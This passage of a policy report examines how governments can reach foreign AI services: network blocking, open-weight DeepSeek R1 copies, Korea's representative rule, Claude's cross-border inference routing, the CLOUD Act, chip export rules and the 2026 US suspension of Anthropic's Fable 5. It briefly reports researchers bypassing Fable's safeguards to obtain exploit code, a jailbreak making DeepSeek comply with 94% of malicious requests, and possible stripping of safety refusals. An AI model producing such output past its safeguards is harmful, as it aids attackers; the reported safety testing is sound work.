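In all three cases where access changed, the provider made the change voluntarily or nearly so, and the one attempt to get another party to change access failed.

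### Blocking the network

A government can also order internet providers to block a chatbot. They can refuse to translate its web address into an IP address, or they can discard all traffic to that IP address. A VPN gets around both methods. Discarding traffic can also cut off unrelated services, because cloud companies often put many customers behind one IP address. Blocking by web address sometimes goes wrong too, as in October 2024, when Italy's automated anti-piracy system blocked part of Google Drive by mistake.

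China's rules on generative AI rely on this kind of measure for services from abroad. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Under Article 20, if a service provided from outside the country breaks the rules, the national internet regulator notifies the "relevant institutions", which then take technical or other measures against it. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or even be told. Unlike most countries, China already had the equipment and staff for this because it filtered foreign websites on a large scale. OpenAI has also never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and it began refusing API traffic from there in July 2024. The Chinese authorities keep ChatGPT away from most of the public but get no information from OpenAI about its models.

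### The same weights on other servers

After OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy, its models could still be used legally there, but only through OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. DeepSeek's R1 is different because its licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the published weights. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue on 29 January 2025, the day before the Garante's order, and Amazon followed a day later. A company in Milan could run the model on either service without sending DeepSeek any data. The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs a powerful server, but DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which run on an ordinary laptop.

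Privacy authorities have little reason to oppose hosting R1 in Europe. Kamp objected to data going to China, and a question answered by R1 in a Frankfurt data centre never goes there. In that sense, it was sensible to remove the app and leave the weights alone.

Removing DeepSeek's own app would not solve a safety regulator's problem. If R1 could help someone design a weapon, it could do so from any server, and all the other copies would remain in use. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions that DeepSeek's version avoided. Someone else could use similar methods to remove safety refusals, and DeepSeek could not recall the modified model.

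In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. It covers DeepSeek's own products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", wherever the model runs, according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026). The security expert Katie Moussouris noted that the order does not define "developed using". It might cover a program whose author once used DeepSeek to test some code, and no supplier could prove this never happened. She added that most of the risks the department named concern data flowing to DeepSeek's servers, which hosting the model in the United States would avoid.

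The order can work because it is addressed to government offices, which have to obey, and to suppliers who want their business. It does not bind private users. To remove R1 from a whole country, a regulator would have to act against every cloud company hosting it and every private copy. Large hosts such as Microsoft have offices and customers nearly everywhere, so the regulator could reach most commercial use through them. It could do little about someone who had already downloaded the weights.

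### South Korea's representative for AI companies

DeepSeek's local agent gave the Korean privacy commission somebody to talk to. South Korea has since written a similar duty into its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Under Article 36, a company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a representative there in writing and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT if it is large enough. The implementing decree sets three main thresholds, and meeting one of them suffices:

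- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly €600 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly €6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year.

The representative has safety duties, at least on paper. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and the representative submits the results to the ministry. The representative also helps with the duties for "high-impact" AI, the Act's term for systems used in areas such as health care, energy and hiring. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them.

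Few models fall under the first group of duties because the decree applies them only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold and about thirty times the compute used to train R1's base model.

A company that appoints no representative or ignores a ministry order to stop or correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about €18,000. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. A large provider will probably appoint a representative anyway because doing so is cheap and the company wants good relations with Seoul. A fine this small would have little effect on one that refuses, so the ministry would then need something like the privacy commission's pressure on downloads.

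### Which safety duties could this secure?

The threat of losing users produced information as well as new buttons. In May 2023, three weeks after ChatGPT's return, OpenAI sent a letter answering the Garante's written questions about how the service worked. The letter described three sources of training data (the public internet, licensed material, and text from users and hired trainers) and what OpenAI did to filter out personal details. OpenAI attached an assessment of the risks to people's privacy. It had written a first draft of the assessment in February, before the ban, but the version it sent had the same date as the letter. An AI safety regulator could demand a risk assessment in the same way and would probably get one.

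It would have much more trouble finding out whether the assessment was any good. Most of what OpenAI and DeepSeek changed is visible from outside. An official in Rome can open ChatGPT and see whether it asks for a date of birth, and a technician in Seoul can record which servers an app contacts. Anyone can also see the warning in Italian that DeepSeek promised the AGCM, but the AGCM would need the company's records to check whether it had kept its promise to invest in technology that reduces false answers.

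Access for official testers comes closest to the conditions that the Garante set in 2023. A regulator could keep a chatbot blocked until its own experts had tested the model with the safeguards switched off. It would have to require the tests before lifting the block, because the Garante waited a long time for the two conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return. It would also have to be prepared for a long block. In March 2023, ChatGPT was four months old and few Italian businesses depended on it. Blocking a leading model today would bring the same complaints from local businesses that might make the Commission hesitate to withdraw one.

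Incident reporting is harder to enforce this way. The duty is ongoing, and the regulator can punish a missing report only if it learns of the incident from someone else. The March 2023 fault became public because users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. Outsiders may not notice when an internal model breaks out of a test or a customer uses a chatbot to plan an attack. A company might also become less willing to report incidents if it expects the regulator to respond by cutting off its service.

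When a model's weights are published, a government can do part of the evaluation without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, whose weights it had run on its own servers. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But the testers could not learn from the weights how people had misused DeepSeek's own service, or what the company was training next.

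## One model served from many countries

Authorities in Berlin and Seoul objected to where DeepSeek sent users' data. With other large providers, the destination can change from one question to the next, as in the Lyon example. Anthropic's Claude models are a convenient case because customers can get them from Anthropic itself or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and each route has its own rules on location.

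### Where Claude runs

A developer who uses Anthropic's own API can attach a location setting to every request. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two values: "us", which keeps inference in the United States, and "global", the default, which allows any available location. Neither keeps a request in Europe or the Gulf. By default, Anthropic may send business customers' requests to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia unless they have agreed on something else, according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*

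Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, offers Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS groups its data centres into Regions, such as Frankfurt or Mumbai, and AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three ways to route a request:

- In-Region: AWS processes the request entirely in the Region the customer names.
- Geographic: AWS picks a Region within a larger area, such as the EU, Japan or India.
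- Global: AWS picks any commercial Region in the world that supports the model.

The options depend on the model and on the Region where the request enters. A customer in London can keep Claude Opus 5.5 in London, while one in Frankfurt can only keep it within Amazon's EU group. For Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's most capable public line, AWS lists only global routing from its European Regions, so a European customer's request may run on another continent. American and Canadian customers can keep that model within a geography.

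Some customers cannot accept having their requests processed in other countries. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article, describes an organisation whose compliance team wanted requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to be processed in London, "not merely called from London". AWS's engineers first tried the newest Bedrock interface, but ran into a limitation and went back to an older interface.

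Google has the same three levels, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are available in a single region, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Newer models run somewhere in the US, somewhere in the EU, or wherever Google has free capacity. Google Cloud has advised customers with location requirements not to use its global option, because they can't control or know which region handles a request.

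Microsoft offers global routing for Claude or, for some models, routing within the United States. In either case, Anthropic operates the model, on Microsoft's servers or its own, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A customer can still get an address in Europe, which has caused some confusion. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a user pointing out that Claude's Swedish address comes with global routing, "so inference can happen anywhere". Another user said a big Dutch bank had banned Claude on the platform for this reason.

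| Route to Claude | Location choices for newer models | Price of a narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | US or global | 10% more for the US |
| Amazon | Global; a geography or single Region for some models | More than global for some models |
| Google | US, EU or global | 10% more |
| Microsoft | Global; US for some models | 10% more for the US |

Anthropic and the cloud company decide which options exist, the business customer picks one, and routing software selects the data centre. The person typing the question usually has no say in these choices.

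The main reason to route requests globally is to use spare capacity. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains that customers may hit limits at busy times, and that using computers in other Regions can ease those limits. In India, busy times include Diwali, tax season and cricket tournaments, according to daily.dev's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*, a summary of another AWS post. Li, a Google engineer, gives a similar reason for pooling capacity within the US or the EU.

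Suppose customers in India need 100 servers during their working day and 20 at night, and customers in America need the same at opposite hours. Serving each group from its own country takes 200 servers, while sharing servers between the countries takes only 120. This helps explain why companies charge less for global routing.

Distance usually adds little to the time a user waits for an answer. A signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel the 11,000 km or so from the Gulf to Virginia, but a model may take several seconds to write a long answer. An idle data centre on another continent can easily be faster than a crowded one nearby. Distance matters more for voice assistants, because people notice short pauses in speech.

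### A request from Abu Dhabi

Suppose an engineering firm in Abu Dhabi uses Claude Opus 5.5 through Amazon Bedrock to summarise a contract. Its software sends the text to Bedrock's address in the UAE Region, with a model name that starts with "global". AWS checks the firm's permissions, and its routing software picks a destination, say Ireland. Chips in Ireland process the contract and generate the summary, which reaches Abu Dhabi a few seconds later. AWS charges the rate for the UAE Region, so the bill doesn't show that the contract was processed in Ireland.

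The firm can't change this with a setting, because global routing is the only option AWS lists for using current Claude models from the UAE. Basudan's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* lists better resilience as one of the advantages of global routing for customers in the UAE and Bahrain.

According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the contract may also go to Regions that the firm never enabled in its Amazon account. If the firm's own policies block even one of the possible destinations, the request fails. AWS fixes the list of destinations for each geographic option but adds new Regions to the global one over time, so a firm using the global option could start sending contracts to another country without changing anything itself.

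Buyers do not always realise this. *The First Question Isn’t Which Model. It’s Which Country*, a newsletter article by an AI consultant, describes a UAE public-sector tender that required data to be both stored and processed inside the country. The tender seemed to assume that ordinary business AI tools could do this. The consultant found only a few options that met the requirement, all with restrictions, and Claude through Amazon was not among them. Old announcements add to the confusion. For example, Microsoft said in October 2025 that it expected to process Copilot requests in the UAE by early 2026, but later moved the date to the end of the year.

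The Abu Dhabi firm could use a different model. Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite can run entirely in the UAE Region, though the newer Nova 2 Lite is available there only with global routing. Telnyx's *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* advertises Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with published weights, running on the company's own chips in Dubai. Telnyx says local processing saves 200 to 400 milliseconds per request, but it has a commercial interest in that claim. The firm could also use an OpenAI model.

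### Stored in one country, processed in another

OpenAI offers to store a customer's conversations and files in a chosen place (data residency) and, in some places, to run the model there too (inference residency). OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten places for storage but only three for inference: the United States, the UAE, and Europe, which here means the European Economic Area and Switzerland. A Japanese company can therefore keep its conversations in Japan while the model runs in another country.

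OpenAI offered European customers local storage in February 2025 and local inference in January 2026, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). During the eleven months between, a company could truthfully say that its ChatGPT data was stored in Europe without knowing where the model processed it.

OpenAI's UAE option runs only GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 family, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. It also lacks image generation and some search and memory features.

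Even then, the promise covers only work on GPUs, the chips that run the model. Other computers, possibly abroad, may check logins, route requests and extract text from uploaded files. If the Abu Dhabi firm uploads its contract as a PDF, a computer in another country may extract the whole text before a GPU in the UAE summarises it.

Anthropic also has separate settings for where data is stored and where inference runs, and it offers API customers storage only in the United States. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that connected services such as Slack or Google Drive may process data outside the US even when Claude runs inside it.

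### Is it feasible to keep inference in one country?

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty technical ways to govern inference by how ready they are for use. "Jurisdiction-bounded inference", which restricts processing to particular countries or regions, gets the best of four ratings, "currently deployable", as does recording which region handled a request.

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as it stood in May 2026. A mechanism gets the top rating if at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production. Ansari separately assesses whether the mechanism would withstand attempts to evade it. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari's ratings for five.

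The rating is partly fair, since companies do sell these settings. But documentation can't show whether they are applied to every request, and they cover few countries. Ansari counts Anthropic's setting as evidence, though it can only restrict processing to the United States. An American regulator could require companies to use it now, but a regulator in Abu Dhabi would first have to persuade Anthropic or a cloud company to run Claude there.

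Ansari also tests each mechanism against different kinds of adversary. Location limits are adequate against a company with few resources that runs models for others and wants to evade the rules, but not against a government that does the same on its own servers, because it never uses the platforms that apply the limits. Networks that split one request among computers in several countries also weaken location limits, since no single country hosts the whole computation.

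### Contracts, logs and audits

A regulator that wanted to verify a provider's promise about where it processes requests could start with the contract. If the provider agreed to process a customer's requests in the EU but sends them to Oregon, the customer may have a claim, but can't bring it until someone notices where the requests went.

Logs are more informative, although the companies being checked write them. AWS records which Region processed each request, and Anthropic's API returns a field that indicates where inference ran. But Anthropic documents only two values for its location setting, so the field may just read "global" for a customer with global routing. Ansari adds that such records usually show where the platform admitted and routed a request, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of where the hardware was. In May, Google's logging service for partner models such as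 Claude worked only with single-region addresses, which the newest Claude models don't have.

An audit could check those records against physical evidence. Auditors could ask which sites hold a copy of the weights, since a site without one cannot run the model by itself. They could send test requests and look for them in the machine records at the local data centre. They could also compare the number of words a company claims to have produced locally with the number the chips there could produce. If the company reports ten times that number, most of the words were produced elsewhere.

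All of this requires access to the company's sites and records. An authority that cannot get a risk assessment from a foreign provider will have similar trouble getting the provider's server records.

### What network delay can prove

Officials can measure network delay without anyone's permission. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If an official in Abu Dhabi sends a message and receives a reply 20 milliseconds later, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds for each direction. The machine that replied can therefore be no farther away than

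200 km/ms × (20 ms ÷ 2) = 2,000 km.

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and machines need time to respond. But a circle of that size around Abu Dhabi includes Riyadh, Tehran and Karachi. AWS has another Region in Bahrain, about 430 km away, and the official would need a reply within about 4 milliseconds to rule it out.

A slow reply doesn't prove that the machine is far away, since a nearby server may be busy. If hundreds of attempts at different hours never produced a reply in under 100 milliseconds, the official would have reason to suspect that the machine is far away, but wouldn't have proof.

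The larger problem is that models answer too slowly for this test. If the first word takes 500 milliseconds to arrive, the same formula gives a maximum distance of 50,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the test rules out no location. A reply within 20 milliseconds almost certainly comes from a machine that responds before a large model has written anything, such as the one that opens the connection.

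That machine may be far from the model. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's list of suppliers, shows that the internet company Cloudflare routes traffic for all Anthropic products from locations "local to customer". A Cloudflare machine in the Gulf could accept the connection within milliseconds and pass the question on to Oregon. The official would have shown where the reply came from, but not where the model ran.

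The test would be stronger if only the chip running the model could produce a valid response, such as a cryptographic signature. Ansari found that none of the four companies offered API customers this kind of hardware proof.

### If the law followed the server

Uncertainty about location would matter much more if a provider's duties depended on it. Suppose Ireland required providers to report dangerous requests processed on its territory, India required a label on every answer produced there, and Oregon required neither. If the Abu Dhabi firm asked three questions in one conversation and AWS sent them to Dublin, Mumbai and Oregon, the first answer would be subject to the reporting duty, the second would need a label, and the third would be subject to neither rule, even though the user, model and provider were the same. Mumbai and Oregon would also both receive the contract, because software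 normally sends the earlier conversation with each new question.

An AI agent would make this worse, because it may send thousands of requests overnight. If it broke into a hospital's network, investigators would have to find out where each command was computed before they knew which law applied to it.

Ansari points out that one request can involve four countries: those of the user, the provider, the data centre and the company that made the chips. Governments then have to agree on common rules or accept different ones in each country.

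Duties tied to servers would also be easy to avoid. If India's labelling rule were expensive to follow, a provider could stop routing requests to Mumbai and serve its Indian customers from Singapore. It would lose some capacity but keep its customers. By contrast, it would have to give up its European market to avoid the EU AI Act's duties for model providers.

### Requiring local inference

A government could instead require providers to answer its residents' questions on servers inside the country. A reasonable argument for this is that inspectors could enter the data centre, and a court could summon its operator and order someone to produce its logs. Confidential documents would also pass through fewer foreign computers, provided that the rule covered storage and the extraction of text from files as well as the model.

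Local inference would cost more. A firm that spends €1 million a year on Claude through Google would pay about €100,000 extra to keep inference in the EU, where Google already has large data centres. Inference in a small country would probably cost much more, because the country would need enough chips for its own busiest hour and could not use idle ones abroad. Providers might decide that some markets were not worth serving. In the UAE, a strict rule today would leave the Abu Dhabi firm without Opus 5.5, at least through Amazon or Anthropic's own API.

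Concentrating inference in one country also makes it vulnerable. Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre project because of the Iran war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nagraj (2026) reports in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* that Oracle is reluctant to reveal the locations of its new Gulf data centres after Iran targeted several in the region. If an attack destroyed the only local site, a hospital that had to use local inference would lose its AI tools, while one with global routing might have no interruption. Each new site also needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

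For AI safety, the main weakness of such a rule is that a model can do the same harm from any server, as with DeepSeek's R1. Hosting a model in a local data centre does not ensure that anyone tests it for dangerous abilities or reports incidents. The rule might even make things worse if it pushed customers towards older or less carefully tested models that were available locally.

Requiring local inference makes more sense for particular kinds of data, such as medical records or government contracts. The buyer can write the requirement into the tender, as the UAE authority did, and decide whether it is worth the extra cost. A safety regulator would get more from requiring providers to record where each request ran and to hand over that record after an incident. AWS already keeps such a record for its customers, and providers would not have to build data centres to comply.

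## American control over models and servers abroad

A customer who keeps inference in one country still depends on the government of the country where the server operator is based. If a hospital processes its AI requests in Frankfurt through an American cloud company, an American court can order the company to hand over the hospital's files. The American government can also order the company to stop offering a model in Frankfurt. US prosecutors demanded emails from a Dublin data centre in 2013, and in June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models offline around the world.

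### Emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin because it stored accounts near where users said they lived, without checking. It handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, though its staff could have retrieved them from the United States.

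The government relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data held by service providers. It argued that a warrant under the Act works like a subpoena, which requires a company to produce any material it controls, wherever that material is stored. Microsoft replied that a warrant authorises a search and that American warrants do not apply abroad.

The trial court sided with the government, but in July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it says otherwise, and the 1986 Act did not mention data abroad. The government reasonably replied that Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States. But the judges decided that the Act's main purpose was to protect users' privacy, and that Microsoft would invade the user's privacy in Dublin, where it would access the emails.

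Under the ruling, whether a warrant applied depended on where the data was stored, which depended on what the user had typed into a form. A suspect in New York could put his emails beyond a warrant's reach by claiming to live in Ireland. The rule seemed even stranger when applied to Google, whose software automatically moved parts of an account between data centres, much as routing software now moves model requests. When Google relied on the Microsoft ruling, several judges elsewhere in the country declined to follow it.

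The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act, which President Trump signed on 23 March 2018, requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

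The same applies to a European user's chatbot conversations, even if the American company stores them in Frankfurt. A European subsidiary protects the user only if the American parent actually cannot access the data. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, and the CLOUD Act does not require the provider to break the encryption. Encryption is less helpful with AI, because the chips normally have to process a question in unencrypted form to answer it.

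The Act is about evidence, so it does not authorise anyone to test a model or switch one off. But its principle would suit a safety regulator that wanted a foreign provider's logs, wherever they were stored. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has applied the same principle to criminal cases, letting authorities demand data from companies that serve the EU, wherever the data is.

### The European rule on foreign orders

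Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU law recognises a foreign court or authority's order for a company to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Under such a treaty, the United States would send its request to Ireland, and Irish authorities would order Microsoft to produce the emails. Ireland told the American courts that it was willing to consider such a request. Police dislike this route mainly because it can take many months.

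A company that gets an American order for European data can face contempt of court in New York if it refuses and a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies. Some American requests may avoid this conflict, because Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data intact. However, the European Data Protection Board interpreted those grounds narrowly when it assessed the CLOUD Act in 2019.

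The CLOUD Act has its own procedure for such conflicts. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the user is a foreigner living abroad and compliance might break the law of a country that has signed a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without one, a provider can only ask the judge to take European law into account under more general principles.

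It is hard to tell how often companies face this choice. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He added that such a transfer had never happened.

Article 48 gives a company a legal reason to resist an American demand for data. There is no equivalent protection against an American order to stop serving a model, because European law generally does not require a company to keep selling one.

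### Renting a chip is not exporting it

The United States controls exports of sensitive technology through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers" to a new user within a foreign country. An advanced chip can therefore need a licence both when it is shipped from California to a buyer in Malaysia and when that buyer transfers it to a second buyer there.

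The export rules depend on a transfer of controlled equipment, software or technology. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that letting customers run programs on remote computers fell outside the rules, because the provider did not send the customer any of these. The Bureau considered the question again in 2014 for a customer who used software in the cloud without downloading it. Customers who send controlled technology abroad through the service are themselves the exporters, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

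This rule made sense for ordinary business software, because without it foreigners might have needed licences to use a spreadsheet. It works badly for AI chips. The United States restricts their sale to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, but renting a chip provides the same computing power as buying one.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, verify customers' identities, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered customers who rent computers to run their own software, so foreign chatbot subscribers would not have needed to verify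 their identities.

The department never issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement, though the identity checks were based on an order he had signed at the end of his first term. Congress has since considered a much weaker measure. The Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June 2026, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

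The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences to send advanced chips to much of the world, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the country. It also created the first export control on model weights, which covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foreigner could still have used such a model over the internet without a licence, but its developer might have needed one to keep a copy in a data centre abroad. The rule would have given the US government some control over which countries could host the most capable models.

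On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Companies do not have to follow the rule, but lawyers describe its status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

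BIS left one restriction on renting chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, guidance from 2025 warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to provide advanced chips for training AI models that could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. This restriction would matter only if a cloud company knew or suspected a good deal about its customer's plans.

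### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let Commerce regulate chip rentals directly by adding "remote access" to the activities that export law covers. BIS could then require a licence for using a chip over a network as well as for buying one. In the House debate on the bill, Representative Bill Huizenga argued that people who can't buy a chip shouldn't be able to rent it either (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

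The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows no further progress. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, arguing that existing law "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

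The bill's text is broader than the case its supporters made for it, which was almost entirely about China and chips. One supporter, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Its definition covers any "foreign person" who uses any controlled item through a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously endanger American national security or foreign policy. A French engineer using an American model could be covered if the model were a controlled item. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about new rules but would not need their approval.

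Five months after the House vote, the Commerce Department acted as if it already had this power.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

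The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the technique made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

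On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents, and even Anthropic's foreign employees.

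Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, in The Express Tribune, reports that Anthropic also asked AWS to cut off "all users in all regions". Customers of data centres in Ireland and India lost access to the models without any American official having to ask an Irish or Indian court. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

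| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | Selected organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations first; Anthropic was discussing access for others with the government |

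The partial return of Mythos on 26 June favoured Americans. Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 companies and agencies, and that all the companies were based in the United States. The partners' foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's.

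On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

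The government had other reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might damage confidence in the American AI industry, and American customers were losing access as well. A legal technology company with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users and cut off only them, the government would have faced less pressure at home to restore access. Checks like those Commerce proposed for cloud customers in 2024 would make such a selective cutoff possible if they were extended to chatbots.

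### Was a chatbot's answer an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown explains. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its exports might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies about Chinese customers, but Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world.

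Another question is whether anything was exported. Under the rules on "deemed exports", a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay casts doubt on whether this fits a chatbot, because users get answers without seeing the weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.

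Commerce might reply, according to the essay, that access to a model could eventually give away the technology itself, because someone can ask the model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But software engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and under the export rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is expressly not a deemed export.

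Rozenshtein considers three things the government might control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and all foreign use. The weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. The government could also control dangerous answers, such as working attack code, if they count as information needed to develop or use controlled items. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify, because the government would have to argue that the filters were too unreliable to stop those answers, which was the factual point in dispute.

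The Remote Access Security Act weakens the government's case because members of Congress from both parties had supported the bill on the understanding that Commerce could not yet regulate remote use. Four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the notice procedure for emerging technologies and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

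Courts may never rule on this, because Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit. But Anthropic obeyed within hours an order that several lawyers thought legally doubtful, while Clearview has ignored fines from European authorities for years. Anthropic's executives live in the United States and could have faced prosecution there.

### The reaction in Europe

The cut-off affected European governments as well as companies. Although the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, it took a defensive tool from friendly governments, at least for a while. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access, and that the Commission had to talk to the White House about restoring it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*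 (2026) says that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

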